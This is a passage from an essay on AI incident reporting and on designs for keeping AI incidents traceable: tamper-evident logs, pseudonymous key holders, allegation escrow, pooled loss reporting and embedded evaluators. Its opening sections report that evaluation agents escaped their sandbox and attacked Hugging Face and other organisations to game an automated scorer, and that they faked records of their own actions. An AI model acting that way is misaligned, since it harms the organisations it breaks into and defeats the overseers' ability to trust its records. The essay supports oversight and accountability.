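| Whose models were responsible | Exact matches between two investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| How many agents took part, and why | Agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning | OpenAI, which shared a selection |
| What instructions the agents had | The prompt | OpenAI, which had not published it by late August |
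| Whether OpenAI could have acted sooner | Earlier alerts and staff decisions | OpenAI |

The cause was harder to establish. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, later received about 1,300 agent transcripts and read the agents' reasoning to find out why about 700 agents had joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they concluded the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

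Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the hardest 22%. This aggregate figure supports OpenAI's view that very hard or impossible tasks encouraged the behaviour, but it fits both accounts of the motive. Only the individual transcripts could help decide between them.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because the agents had altered some records of their own actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face's log was valuable partly because a separate company had kept it, so investigators could check one side's records against the other's.

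Having logs also didn't guarantee that anyone would understand them in time. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to unusual activity in the evaluation, and they advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood couldn't determine how well the company had handled those signals because they had agreed not to examine the effectiveness of its safeguards or its investigation.

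### Reportable or not

A senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena explain that the threshold is hard to meet because of how the law defines its four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires a model to have used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

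KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. The law's wording supports their reading. They think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy.

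Deception was also uncertain when they wrote in July, because nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood published their evidence of altered records on 26 August, sixteen days after the official spoke. That evidence might not have changed the state's conclusion, since the agents seem to have been trying mainly to fool the scorer. Still, it came from transcripts that OpenAI shared voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a report is supposed to produce the information, but the law requires a report only once much of that information is known.

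The law is less clear in the EU, where OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property, so it arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

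The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In another case, RubyGems, the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

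OpenAI now wants California to widen SB 53 to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would do little for a triage patient, because the patient's harm involves no break-in and the law applies only to frontier developers.

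### Attribution and preservation

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends changes to the American and European rules. Two of its seven recommendations directly concern traceability: governments should require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions and specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

The Hugging Face case shows why attribution matters. The victim had a detailed log but learned whose agents had attacked it only through a chance overlap with OpenAI's investigation. Other victims had to wait for the developer to tell them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. If an agent's actions carried a reliable mark of their origin, the victim could contact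 the developer directly. It is uncertain how well this would work against agents that falsify their own records.

It is important to preserve evidence because even a well-intentioned cleanup can easily destroy it. After a breach, a company first has to shut down the affected machines, replace credentials and remove whatever the intruder left behind. OpenAI saved files before removing them, and found the matching credentials among the saved files. A company that cleaned up faster might have ended the attack just as well and never learned that its own agents were responsible.

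GovAI also wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. The remaining recommendations are to pilot legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan and carry out fixes and share the lessons.

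More reports would give more people access to more sensitive data. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and aggregate reports, so that companies aren't punished for finding problems. That would suit a regulator who wants to know how often agents leave their test environments. But if OpenAI and Hugging Face had each added the same incident to an anonymous quarterly total, the regulator would have counted it twice and had no way to tell.

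Keeping the details can put people's privacy at risk. The transcripts in the OpenAI case recorded software agents taking a test, but a medical chatbot's transcripts would record its users' symptoms. A rule requiring every developer to preserve everything would create large collections of such records, each as attractive to intruders as the bank regulator's email system was.

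## Ways to keep single events traceable while limiting exposure

A company can keep a full record of every event while letting very few people read it. Several designs do this by controlling who may open which parts of the record, and when. An investigator can then read the actual entry about the man with back pain instead of a statistic that includes him.

### A tamper-evident log, step by step

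A tamper-evident log is a list of events that its owner can add to but can't secretly change. It is built on a Merkle tree, the tree of hashes that fixes many records at once. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers started in 2013 to help people spot fraudulent website certificates. In the triage case, a log could work like this:

1. The hospital numbers and signs each request before sending it. When the model answers, the company's software writes an entry with separate fields for the time, the request number, the model version, each measurement and the ranking.
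2. The software hashes every field with its own random number, then combines these hashes into one hash for the whole entry. The hospital gets a signed receipt.
3. Every hour, the software adds the new entries to the tree and sends the new root to the regulator, which stores it with the time of arrival.
4. After the man collapses, the regulator asks for his entry. The company hands over the fields that matter, their random numbers, the hashes of the fields that stay closed, and the neighbouring hashes in the tree.
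5. The regulator recomputes the root and compares it with the one it received that night.

After a year at 50,000 rankings a day, the neighbouring hashes for one entry total only 800 bytes. The regulator holds no patient data until it asks for an entry.

Because the tree keeps growing, the regulator also has to check that each new version still contains the old one. Say the log had four entries at ten o'clock, with root $R_4$, and eight at eleven, with root $R_8$. If nobody has touched the old entries, then

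$$R_8 = H(R_4, R_{5\text{–}8}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $R_{5\text{–}8}$ is the root of the four new entries. The company sends that one extra hash, and the regulator does the sum. For less convenient numbers of entries it takes a few more hashes.

How often the company lodges a root matters because it can still rewrite an entry until the root covering that entry is held outside the company. The man collapsed the next morning, so an hourly root would have locked his entry long before anyone had a reason to alter it. If the company had lodged only one root a day, at noon, it might have had several hours after the collapse to change the entry.

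### What the opened entry proves

The company blames the nurse for typing the wrong blood pressure. Suppose the opened entry shows a systolic pressure of 128, but the bedside monitor stored 182. If the hospital's signed request also contains 128, the error happened inside the hospital, before the request went out. If the request contains 182, the error happened on the company's side. The log alone would prove only that the company had recorded 128 by eleven that night. The hospital's signature is needed to show whether the company correctly recorded the value it received.

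The log can also help find other patients ranked by a faulty version. The company opens only the version field for every entry from that night. The entries have consecutive positions in the tree, so omitting one would leave a visible gap. The company then also opens the ranking for entries with the faulty version. The regulator learns how many patients that version ranked as low urgency without seeing anyone's diagnosis.

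None of this works for an event that never entered the log. If the software crashed before writing the entry, or someone at the hospital was using a test copy of the model that wasn't connected to the log, there is no hash to open, and every root would still check out. Request numbers and receipts help with deliberate omissions. If the log has the hospital's requests 4,816 and 4,818 but not 4,817, someone has to explain the gap, and a hospital with a receipt can prove that the company promised to include the entry. Publishing the roots prevents a company from showing one log to the regulator and another to the hospital, because both would compare their entries against the same root.

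### Names under a separate key

The regulator now knows that the faulty version ranked, say, 40 patients as low urgency, and someone has to call them. If the log contained names, the company would hold a list of everyone who visited an emergency department. The hospital can instead send a pseudonym for each patient and let a third party hold the key that links each pseudonym to a patient number.

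The hospital sends the patient number to the key holder, which encrypts it and returns the result as a pseudonym. The hospital then sends the medical details to the company under this pseudonym. The company therefore receives the medical details without patients' names, while the key holder receives only the patient numbers. After the incident, the regulator passes the 40 pseudonyms to the key holder, which decrypts them and tells each hospital which patients to call. Medical research registries in Germany have long used trustees of this kind.

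Simply hashing the patient number wouldn't be enough, since a single graphics processor could try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in minutes.

The key holder is another party that people must trust, and an attractive target for attackers. Splitting the key among three organisations, so that decrypting a pseudonym requires any two of them to cooperate, makes a single break-in or corrupt employee much less dangerous. Splitting the key doesn't help when the details in an entry identify someone. If a local newspaper reported on a 54-year-old man with a torn artery, a company employee could probably find his entry.

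### Keeping evidence and erasing it

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Removing an entry completely from a tamper-evident log would change the root, but a company can respond to an erasure request by deleting the entry and its random numbers and keeping only the hash. Without the random numbers, nobody can test guesses about the entry against the hash. Keeping the hash leaves the root unchanged, so all the other entries can still be verified.

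Erasing a person's data can make it impossible to trace them after an incident. If one of the 40 patients had asked the company to delete his data a week before anyone noticed the faulty update, nobody could have found him to warn him. The man with back pain could even destroy the best evidence for his own claim, because people rarely know when they ask for deletion that they will need the record later.

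One compromise is to destroy the link between a record and a person before deleting the record. The key holder could use a new key every month to generate pseudonyms and destroy each key after, for example, two years, unless a regulator has ordered it to wait. Old entries would still show what the model did, but nobody could tell which patient was involved unless they recognised the patient from the details. However, because the same patient gets a different pseudonym each month, an investigator would need the key holder's help to trace harm that develops slowly over several visits.

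Courts can override deletion. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge handling copyright suits against OpenAI by The New York Times and others, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI had to preserve new conversations until late September. During those months, millions of people who had no part in the dispute could not control whether their chats were deleted, because some of those chats might have been evidence.

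### Reports that stay sealed until they match

A log helps once somebody knows that something went wrong. If five hospitals each see one strange ranking, each may well blame its own nurse and not report it. An allegation escrow is meant for this situation, and keeps each report sealed until enough other people have reported the same thing.

Callisto, an American non-profit for survivors of sexual assault, published a cryptographic version in 2018, in a paper by Rajan, Qin and colleagues. A survivor may be unwilling to accuse someone alone but willing to act if there is another victim. She enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as the address of a social media profile. A separate server applies its secret key to this identifier without seeing it, and her computer derives three numbers from the result: a matching tag, a slope $a$ and a secret $k$. Anyone who names the same person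 gets the same three numbers. Her own user number is $x$, and she submits the tag together with one point on a line:

$$s = k + a x.$$

Suppose the triage model's product name gives the slope $a = 5$ and the secret $k = 17$. Hospital A has user number 2 and submits 27. No one can work out the secret from this one point, because a line through it could start at any value. Later, hospital B, with user number 7, submits 52 under the same tag. The slope is $(52 - 27)/(7 - 2) = 5$, so the secret is $27 - 5 \times 2 = 17$, which unlocks both reports. Real systems calculate with remainders of very large numbers. To require three reports, the designers would replace the line with a parabola.

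In Callisto's system, only a counsellor can read the unlocked contact details. The counsellor contacts each survivor, who decides what to do next. If the numbers were computed without the server's secret key, anyone with a copy of the database could compute them for a list of well-known people and see who had been accused.

According to Callisto's own figures, about 15% of the people who used matching in an earlier programme at American colleges found a match. The number of users was small, but no single report could have revealed these connections. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, by Arun, Kate and colleagues (2020), extends the idea by spreading the escrow over several organisations and letting each reporter choose how many matching reports she wants before hers opens.

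An escrow for AI incidents would need some changes. Reports from two hospitals that entered "version 4.2" and "version 4.2.1" would never match, so reporters would have to agree on identifiers, probably the product's name rather than its version. A product's maker could file a fake report to find out who else had complained, so the escrow would have to admit only verified hospitals and reveal matches to an independent investigator. Reports of the worst harms, such as a death, should be released without waiting for a match. Escrow makes more sense for near misses and odd behaviour, which people often aren't required to report.

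### Pooling losses without naming the firm

Firms hide cyberattacks for much the same reasons. In 2020, De Castro, Lo and colleagues described SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology platform that lets firms add up their losses without disclosing any single attack. The firms jointly create an encryption key, and each keeps one part of the matching decryption key. Each firm encrypts its answers to an agreed questionnaire, and a central server adds the encrypted answers without being able to read them. The firms then decrypt only the total, which requires every firm's part of the key, so any firm can stop the decryption by refusing.

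Six large companies took part in the pilot. They compared how far they had adopted 171 security measures and linked the losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. Poor management of security logs was among the costliest failures. Six companies is a small sample, and one very expensive attack can account for much of the total loss across 49 incidents. Still, insurers and security managers rarely see real loss figures, and these companies had been unwilling to share theirs openly.

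AI developers could use SCRAM's method to find out how often agents escape their test environments and which safeguards fail. They would get only aggregate results, because SCRAM never opens an individual record. It therefore couldn't have linked Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI's agents. An escrow with matching identifiers might have done roughly that. Nobody seems to have used either design for AI incidents so far.

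### Twenty million conversations

When a lawsuit involves real records, a judge may prefer simpler protections to any of these designs. The news organisations suing OpenAI wanted to see how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen, and it first proposed handing over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accepted this sample but reserved the right to ask for more. In October 2025, OpenAI instead offered to run search terms over the 20 million conversations and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, which it said would protect users better. The next day, the plaintiffs asked the court for the whole sample.

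Judge Wang sided with them on 7 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had failed to explain how its users' privacy was at risk given the protective order, which restricts what the recipients may do with the data. She refused to reconsider in December. Only the plaintiffs' lawyers may see the conversations, according to Particle.news' *Judge Reaffirms Order Requiring OpenAI to Produce 20 Million De‑Identified ChatGPT Logs*.

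District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He agreed that conversations without any copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. Pearl Cohen explains that he also rejected a comparison with wiretapped phone calls, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that OpenAI had argued Wang should have chosen the option that burdened users' privacy least, but cited no case law for this.

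The court's point about relevance is statistically sound. A search for the plaintiffs' works finds only the conversations that match, but the plaintiffs also need the rest to work out what share of conversations reproduce news articles, or what people mostly use ChatGPT for. A search also misses whatever its designer didn't think of, such as a close paraphrase that never mentions the newspaper. And OpenAI would have run the search on its own records, with an interest in finding little.

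The privacy reasoning is weaker. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, includes the objection that users have no stake in the case and no chance to defend their information. Removing names from free text also doesn't reliably hide who wrote it. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with the user names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they tell search engines. Users' privacy therefore depends largely on the protective order, which relies on lawyers keeping their copies safe.

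A company that wants to answer with noisy counts can't assume that an American court will prefer them, even when they would answer the question. A random sample of conversations is unlikely to help trace a particular harm. If OpenAI stores 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million has a one in a thousand chance of containing any given one.

### Evaluators on the premises

Some AI companies now let outsiders read internal records at the company's offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. According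 to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR employees work at Anthropic, and the company can't veto their reports. It can require some redactions.

METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

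Outsiders can't check the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what evidence is missing, which is much better than if the report looked complete, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows. Bot Mutiny notes that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

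METR compared Anthropic's public report on the risks of its models with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report would have had little basis for disagreeing with Anthropic on this point.

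OpenAI followed with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four assessors with quite different terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the company's post, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. This is close to the access that an event claim requires. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

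Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management, though still within its structure, will see the evidence behind the public version.

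Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

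Critics think this falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal chat. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. By 4 December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

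The restriction on conversations seems to me the most damaging of these for incident work, but the remedy is fairly simple. A list of approved employees is useful only to an investigator who already knows whom to ask.

Working on site also limits how many copies of the records exist. The assessors at both companies use company-supplied equipment, so the records stay in the building. Bank examiners similarly kept their on-site access after the breach at their agency. Attackers also target evaluators. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

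### The designs side by side

| Design | Who sees what | Claims it can check | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Regulator holds hashes; investigator sees the opened fields | Event claims about logged events | The company logged every event, and logged it truthfully |
| Pseudonyms with a key holder | Company sees details without names; key holder sees patient numbers without details | Whom a logged event affected | The company and the key holder don't collude |
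| Allegation escrow | Nobody reads a report until enough match; then a counsellor or investigator does | Whether several reporters name the same source | The key server, and the honesty of the reporters |
| Pooled losses (SCRAM) | Participants see only totals | Population claims about losses and failed safeguards | Firms enter true figures |
| Court-ordered sample | The other side's lawyers see de-identified records | Population claims; event claims only about sampled records | The de-identification, the lawyers and the sampling |
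| Embedded evaluators | Vetted outsiders see internal records; the public sees a redacted report | Both kinds, within the agreed scope | The evaluators' judgement, and the company's choice of what to show |

Logs and evaluators make up for each other's main weakness. An evaluator who reads internal messages and talks to engineers may learn that a team has been running rankings outside the log, which no hash could reveal. If a regulator already holds the log's roots, the company can't alter its records before the evaluator arrives. The triage company could use both at modest cost, since the log needs very little computing and the evaluator needs to open only a few entries. Deciding in advance who may order an entry opened, and on what grounds, is harder, because after a death the company, the hospital and the patient's family will each want a different answer.
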